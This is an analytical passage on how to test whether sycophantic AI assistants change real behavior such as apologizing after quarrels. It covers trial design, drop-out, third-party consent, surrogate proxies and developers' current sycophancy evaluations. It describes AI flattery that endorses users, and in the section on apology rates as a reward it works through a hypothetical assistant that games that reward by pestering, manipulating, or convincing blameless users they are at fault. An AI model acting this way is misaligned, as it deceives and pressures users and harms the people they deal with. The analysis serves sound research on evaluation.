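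Studies often analyze only the participants who finished. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel and Schimpf, 2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to a chatbot session or to surveys alone. The chatbot group was less distressed a month later, but that result covers only "post-session completers". In *SpeakSoftly* (2026), couples spent four weeks opening an app whenever they had a conflict. The analysis included only people who had used it for three conflicts, once in each of its three modes, so it left out couples who quarreled less or gave up on the app.

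Analysis by assigned group shows what happens when people are offered an assistant. To estimate the effect on those who actually used it, researchers can divide the difference in outcome by the difference in use. Suppose 90% of the sycophantic group send their assistant at least one message, and nobody in the neutral group has access to it. If 40% of the neutral group and 34.6% of the sycophantic group apologize, the estimated effect on users is

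(40 − 34.6) / (0.90 − 0) = 6 percentage points.

This works only if people are assigned to groups at random and the assignment affects apologies only through the conversation, so people who never open the chat must behave as they would have in the other group. The same kinds of people must open each assistant, which is likely if the invitations are identical. The researchers should count anyone who sends a first message as a user, rather than require a long conversation, because flattery may keep people talking.

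Levitt used this method to estimate how breaking up affects happiness. After six months, people whose coin had told them to break up were 15.7 points more likely to have done so. The published estimates imply that they were also about 0.42 points happier on a ten-point scale, which gives

0.42 / 0.157 ≈ 2.7 points

for those who broke up because of the coin. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 0.2 to 5.2. The estimate would also be wrong if the coin affected happiness in some other way, for instance by making people who disobeyed it feel guilty. And it applies only to people whose decision a coin could change, not to happy couples.

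### What could distort the results

Asking participants after a week whether they have apologized may prompt some of them to do so. This would affect every group, but it could still hide some of the difference between them. Suppose 40% of one group and 34% of the other would have apologized without being asked, and the question prompts a third of the remaining people in each group to apologize. The rates become 60% and 56%, and the gap falls from six percentage points to four.

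Levitt made the purpose of his surveys hard to guess by including unrelated questions. A trial could do the same and also skip the one-week survey for a randomly chosen half of each group. If that half apologized less often in the first month, the survey probably prompted some of the other half's apologies.

**Unequal drop-out.** Suppose again that 40% of the neutral group and 34% of the sycophantic group apologize. In the neutral group, everyone is equally likely to answer the survey. In the sycophantic group, 95% of those who apologized answer but only 75% of the others do, perhaps because they are tired of the subject. The apology rate among those who answer is then

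(34 × 0.95) / (34 × 0.95 + 66 × 0.75) ≈ 39.5%,

and the effect has almost disappeared.

Drop-out rates vary between studies. Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5% of their participants over two to three weeks, while in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment on political hostility, 180 of 1,104 people (16%) did not return after one week. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of those with an assistant and 10% of those without one dropped out. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference between conditions, but their test statistic and *p*-value fit a comparison of the three assistants only. The two percentages also measure different things, because people with an assistant had to complete 12 conversations and the others only two surveys.

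Keeping people in the trial may matter more than recruiting extra ones. Suppose 15% of each group are missing, and among the rest, 40% of the comparison group and 34% of the sycophantic group apologize. Depending on what the missing people did, the true effect could range from 20 points fewer apologies in the sycophantic group to 10 points more. With 5% missing, the range is about 1 to 11 points fewer, so flattery reduces apologies even under the least favorable assumption. These ranges ignore sampling error, which a larger sample would reduce.

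**Other chatbots.** The researchers can't stop the neutral group from also consulting ChatGPT. In *ASIDE*, 13 of the 20 participants, who were mostly young adults, had used AI tools after conflicts. Suppose 20% of the neutral group get equally strong flattery from their own chatbots, and so do 20% of the people who ignore the trial's sycophantic assistant. Flattery then reaches 92% of one group and 20% of the other. A difference of 5.4 points in apologies would imply an effect of

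5.4 / (0.92 − 0.20) = 7.5 points

on people who received flattery only because of the trial.

Dan may use a chatbot too. A participant interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) described citing his chatbot when he confronted people: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." He also offered to ask it together with the other person. If Ruth brought her chatbot into the conflict this way, Dan might consult his own and come back with the opposite verdict. Random assignment makes Dan's earlier chatbot habits similar across groups on average, and his response to Ruth is part of the effect of her advice. The follow-up should ask about that response, but the analysis shouldn't remove its effect. If both Ruth and Dan enroll, the trial should keep only one of them, chosen at random.

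Many friends make up without anyone's advice, and the group without an assistant would show how many. Recording the date of each apology would show whether an assistant only sped up apologies that would have happened anyway.

### Assigning people to bad advice

If the researchers' prediction is right, the trial will do some harm. With 1,050 people in the sycophantic group and a drop in the apology rate from 40% to 34.1%, about 60 fewer people who deserved an apology would get one within the month. The *Science* live chat carried less of this risk because its participants discussed past conflicts.

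The best argument for running the trial is that people already get approving advice from AI. Cheng and colleagues found that their approving assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Nobody has yet shown how much this changes what people do, and a trial involving a few thousand people could lead to better advice for many millions. But researchers aren't entitled to assign approving advice to someone who came to them for help just because such advice is common.

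A safer design would use an unmodified commercial chatbot for the sycophantic group and make the other assistants less flattering. Nobody would then get worse advice than they could easily have found on their own. But the groups might differ less, so the trial would need more people.

Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support after each session. They also had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counselors grade sample answers to train the filter that caught harmful advice. A trial about quarrels would need its own filter to block suggestions to threaten, follow or publicly shame the other person. An independent committee should review reports of escalation as they arrive and be able to stop the trial for any group.

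Participants should know before they agree that the assistants differ in how much they support or question the user. This needn't ruin the experiment, since banners warning about flattery had little or no measurable effect on repair intention. It is harder to decide when to tell Ruth which assistant she had. Telling her on the first day would undo the treatment, but if the researchers wait six months, her friendship with Dan might be over. They should tell her right after the one-month survey, when the primary outcome is complete and she can still write to him. The six-month results would then measure the effect of receiving flattering advice and later learning that it was flattering. Telling her at one month makes those results less informative, but it is fairer to her.

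### The other person's consent

Dan has not agreed to any part of the trial. Levitt's experiment raised the same problem, which he did not discuss. People made 1,686 coin tosses to help decide whether to break up. If everyone responded to the coin as those who answered the two-month survey did, the half told to leave had about 140 more breakups than the half told to stay. Levitt surveyed friends chosen by the people who tossed the coins, but not the partners whose relationships ended.

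Ruth is free to discuss her quarrel with anyone, including a researcher. Requiring Dan's permission would limit the trial to people who are already cooperating, and would let someone who mistreats a participant block research about the mistreatment. But the researchers deliberately influence how Ruth treats Dan, so they owe him some protection even if they never speak to him. They should collect no more about him than they need, remove his name from her account, and count harm to recipients such as Dan when they decide whether to stop the trial.

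Where it is safe, the researchers could ask Ruth at enrollment for permission to contact Dan. They should write to him only after the one-month survey, since a letter about the quarrel could itself prompt a conversation or another argument. The letter would have to tell him that Ruth is in a study of advice from chatbots, so she needs to agree to that as well. In *ASIDE*, each partner consented separately and either could end the session for both. Dan should likewise be able to refuse without giving a reason, and the researchers should never show either person the other's answers. They also need a plan in case he tells them he is afraid of her.

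Most recipients will probably not take part. Levitt received follow-up answers from both the participant and the friend for only 2,685 of the 22,511 tosses, or 12%, and a friend has more reason to help than someone who is angry with the participant. At that rate, a group of 1,050 would include about 125 pairs in which both people answered. Those pairs may also be unusual. In his study, the coin changed decisions by 31 points among people who had named a friend and by 21 points among everyone else. Recipients who have already made up with the participant will presumably be the most willing to answer, so researchers can use recipients' reports to check participants' accounts, but not to estimate how often quarrels end in reconciliation.

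## Using behavioral outcomes to judge and train assistants

A trial that follows quarrels for six months is too slow for a developer deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August release. A developer working at that pace needs a proxy measure it can collect within days. The proxy has to predict which users will apologize. When a change to the model shifts the proxy, apologies also have to shift by the expected amount.

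### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate index

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks but can't wait years to count them. They may measure the thickness of an artery wall instead. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for such substitutes, and *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four. Applied to a chatbot, they are:

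1. Changing the assistant changes how many people apologize.
2. Changing the assistant changes the proxy.
3. People's scores on the proxy are related to whether they apologize.
4. Among people with the same score, equally many apologize whichever assistant they used.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet because the proxy has to reflect every way the assistant affects apologies. Suppose two assistants leave Ruth equally willing to apologize, but one also helps her work out what to say. She may be more likely to write to Dan after using that one, and a measure of willingness would miss the difference.

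*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Researchers can't check the criteria without data on the final outcome, and a proxy can meet them for one treatment but not for another.

Several early measures together may capture more of an assistant's effect than any one alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines early measures into a single prediction of a long-term outcome and tests this method on a job-training program in California. Using employment in the first six quarters, researchers could have estimated the program's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited the full nine years.

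For apologies, researchers could use data on past users to fit an equation such as

predicted chance of apologizing = *a* + *b*₁ × (willingness after the chat) + *b*₂ × (contact with the other person within a week).

They would then randomly assign new users to the old or new model, calculate each user's predicted chance of apologizing from the first week's measures, and compare the two groups' averages. This gives the right answer only if the early measures capture the model's whole effect on apologies and predict apologies among new users as they did among past users.

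### How a good predictor can fail

Suppose 1,000 people who owe someone an apology use an assistant, which asks at the end of the chat whether they will apologize. The developer then releases a new version that gets more people to say yes by asking repeatedly.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would apologize | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, apologized | 300 (60%) | 340 (49%) |
| Said they would not | 500 | 300 |
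| Of these, apologized | 100 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| All apologies | 400 | 400 |

Based on the old version's rates, the developer would expect

700 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.20 = 480 apologies,

but gets 400, as before. The extra 200 people said yes to end the conversation, and only 20% of them apologized, the same as people who said no.

With both versions, people who said yes were more than twice as likely to apologize as those who said no, so the proxy still predicts apologies across users. It fails because remorse makes people both say yes and apologize, and the new version got more people to say yes without increasing remorse. Prentice's fourth criterion would have exposed the problem, since 60% of those who said yes apologized with the old version and only 49% with the new one.

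If the pestering also put off 40 people who would otherwise have apologized, apologies would fall to 360 even as the proxy rose, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

### What online platforms have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms routinely run experiments for a few weeks or less and use the results to predict effects months later. The participants agreed that nobody can validate such predictions without running some long experiments. They also preferred proxies learned from experiments to those learned from correlations across users, for the reason the example shows.

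Short experiments usually do point in the right direction, at least for the outcomes platforms care about. Netflix compared early predictions with two-month results in 200 past experiments, and the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same in about 95% of them. The details are less impressive. According to *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), 79% of the changes that the index favored also did well at two months, and the index identified 65% of those that did well. If a share *p* of all changes did well, the index missed 0.35*p* and wrongly favored about 0.17*p*, so

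0.35*p* + 0.17*p* ≈ 5%, and *p* ≈ 10%.

A rule that rejected every change would therefore have been right about 90% of the time.

The workshop participants also named content quality as one of the cases where early results tend to be misleading. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. When Facebook stopped penalizing clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may work like clickbait, since it pleases people immediately and any harm comes later. If so, developers should be especially wary of judging it by early results.

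Platforms can also automatically record whether a user returns in six months, but developers of assistants have no automatic way to record whether Ruth apologized to Dan.

### Four possible proxies

Published studies have not tested any of the following measures against apologies that reached the other person.

**Sycophancy scores** are the easiest measure to obtain, because a developer can calculate them without any users. The *Science* experiments offer some support for using them, but they had no neutral arm, so they don't show that reducing flattery alone would make people more willing to repair a relationship.

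Researchers also disagree about what a score should count. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier work that no single measure of agreement captures sycophancy. Keough (2026) argues in *The Granularity Gap* that pass/fail tests hide differences of degree, and instead scored 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini on five-point scales. Clinicians interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were divided on whether affirming a client helps. One said validation was needed in the situation, another said sycophancy "can hinder because it doesn't challenge thinking", and several said it depended on timing. A score that penalizes every affirmation would penalize an assistant that sympathizes with Ruth before asking what she had promised Dan.

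**Mention of the other person's perspective** has weaker support, because the two assistants in the live chat differed in many ways besides how often they mentioned it. Finkel's writing exercise suggests that taking an outsider's view can help couples, but in that exercise the spouses did the thinking themselves. An assistant could also satisfy this measure while still telling the user they were blameless, as in "Dan may see it differently, but you did nothing wrong."

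**Repair intentions** have the best evidence, because experiments on other behaviors show that a change in intentions usually produces a change in behavior about half as large. A developer could use that ratio as a provisional estimate of how much behavior will change. However, the ratio may not apply to apologies, and it would not hold if an assistant pressured people into making promises.

**Users' ratings weeks later** may be no better than immediate ones, although people could know by then how things turned out. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, even though they were less satisfied with their social lives. Each rating concerned the latest conversation,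 so asking about month-old advice might give different results. But if Ruth never writes to Dan, she still won't know a month later how he would have answered.

A trial with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants could record all four measures and then count apologies. With 1,050 people at fault in each group, the 95% interval for a difference in apology rates would be about plus or minus four percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a proxy that predicts an eight-point rise if the true rise is zero, but not if it is five. One trial also couldn't establish how to combine the four measures. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an index learned only from experiments needs at least as many experiments as it has components, and three assistants provide only two independent comparisons.

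### What developers do now

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on artificial relationship scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give in. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This makes the test harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

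Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The company acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The choice of conversations may also have favored the new model. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, the test was harder on Opus 4.6 than a random sample would have been.

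More importantly, the rate that halved is a proxy, and Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The company has proposed follow-up interviews, which Claude would conduct through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Interviews would show what people did, but not what they would have done with different advice, unless Anthropic also randomly varied which model people used.

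OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for a 2025 ChatGPT update, which it later withdrew. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

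In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it, as The Journal's *ChatGPT will not tell people to break up with their partners (anymore)* reported. This keeps ChatGPT from giving a verdict after hearing only one side of the story. But an assistant that never gives a verdict might also fail to tell Ruth that she let Dan down.

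OpenAI's recent safety reports cover related risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, and includes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. The August report on GPT-5.6 used simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but its contents list no separate test of personal advice.

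A result in the August report shows why proxies need checking. In simulated self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users. The discrepancy may be because the simulations were deliberately difficult, and the company said it would investigate. For advice about quarrels, even a test with real users would show only what the assistant wrote, unless someone asked what happened afterwards.

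When Google announced Gemini 3, it said the model was less sycophantic. That claim is also about the model's answers, and it doesn't show whether users treat other people differently.

### If apology rates became a reward

Cheng and colleagues urge developers to optimize for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction. The best argument for training on social outcomes is that the reward would no longer come from the person being flattered. An assistant that told Ruth she was blameless would be penalized if she never wrote to Dan, even if she liked the answer.

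But an assistant could raise the apology rate in many ways besides giving good advice. It could ask Ruth every morning whether she had apologized yet. She might eventually send Dan a grudging "sorry", or tell the assistant she had apologized when she hadn't. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar trick on platforms, where a team measures whether users are active after seven days and then sends them a notification every seven days.

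The assistant could also manipulate her. It has no information about Dan beyond what she has written, but it could tell her that he is probably heartbroken, or that she will lose all her friends if she waits. Training would reinforce any claim that got more users to apologize, so nobody would have to program this.

To avoid rewarding apologies from blameless people, developers could reward only warranted repair and subtract points for unwarranted apologies, but they would need to know who was at fault. Suppose they learn this from the conversation itself, and each warranted apology earns one point while each unwarranted one costs a point. Among 100 people at fault and 100 who are not, a careful assistant obtains 60 warranted and 20 unwarranted apologies, and scores 40. A pushy one obtains 60 of each, which should give it zero. If it also persuades 30 of the blameless people who apologize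 to describe themselves as at fault, it scores

(60 + 30) − 30 = 60,

and beats the careful assistant. Researchers running a trial can prevent this by judging fault from an account written before the advice, but ordinary users don't write one. The users most easily persuaded that they are to blame may also include people whose partners abuse them.

Apologies are also a weak training signal, because detecting even a six-point difference in apology rates takes about 1,050 people at fault for each version of the assistant and a month of waiting. Better proxies would shorten the wait, but only if they still predict apologies after the assistant has been trained on them.

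Using outcomes only to audit the assistant avoids most of these problems. The developer would train the assistant on something else, such as Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and check afterwards whether users treated other people better or worse. Training would then give the assistant no incentive to pester Ruth, and auditors could examine pressure, escalation and unwarranted apologies separately.

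An audit can still become a reward if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of an assistant. Suppose 20 versions all have a true apology rate of 40%, and the developer measures each on 1,050 people at fault. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the highest-scoring version will on average appear almost three points better than it is. If some versions raise the rate by pressuring users, the developer may choose one of those. Testing the chosen version on new users corrects for luck, but detecting pressure requires a separate check.

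For now, behavioral outcomes seem much better suited to auditing assistants than to rewarding them in training. The case for using outcomes as rewards would be stronger if researchers could reliably tell warranted apologies from unwarranted ones at scale, which they can't yet do.

### Audits before release

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require "predeployment behavioral audits", using measures such as theirs, to test how sycophantic a model is and whether it could reinforce users' harmful views of themselves. They argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer sycophantic models. *The New York Times* reported, in an investigation summarized by The Decoder, that OpenAI continued to rely on returning users as a key measure of success.

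An audit before release could catch a bad model before millions of people use it. For example, a flattery test might have stopped the 2025 ChatGPT update if failing it had been enough to block the release.

The main objection is that the proposed measures are unvalidated proxies. A regulator that set a maximum endorsement rate would assume that models below it lead to more repair. Developers could meet the limit by training on the published forum posts, or by making the assistant more critical of everyone, including people who did nothing wrong. An audit should therefore include people who were in the right and use conflicts the developer hasn't seen.

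Auditors would need to test the chat website as well as the API, since Klem and Peters found differences between the two. They would also need to repeat the test after major updates, because a developer can change a chatbot's instructions the day after it passes.

It is also reasonable to worry about letting a government decide what advice people should get about their friends and families. Requiring developers to publish their results, without setting a pass mark, would reduce that risk. The current evidence is also too weak to justify any particular pass mark.

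A workable arrangement would combine a quick audit before release with slower trials of models already in use. The trials would show whether the audit's measures had predicted what users did, and auditors could drop the measures that had not. The developer might replace a model before its trial ended, but the results could still help validate the measures used to audit later models.

Outside researchers should run at least some of these trials, because developers have an interest in the results. Anthropic has tried something similar by letting three research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The company could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise block unfavorable findings. The researchers saw only summaries of the conversations, which protected users but made it hard to notice when Claude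 had misclassified something. Outside researchers would also need users' permission to contact them later to find out whether they had apologized to anyone.
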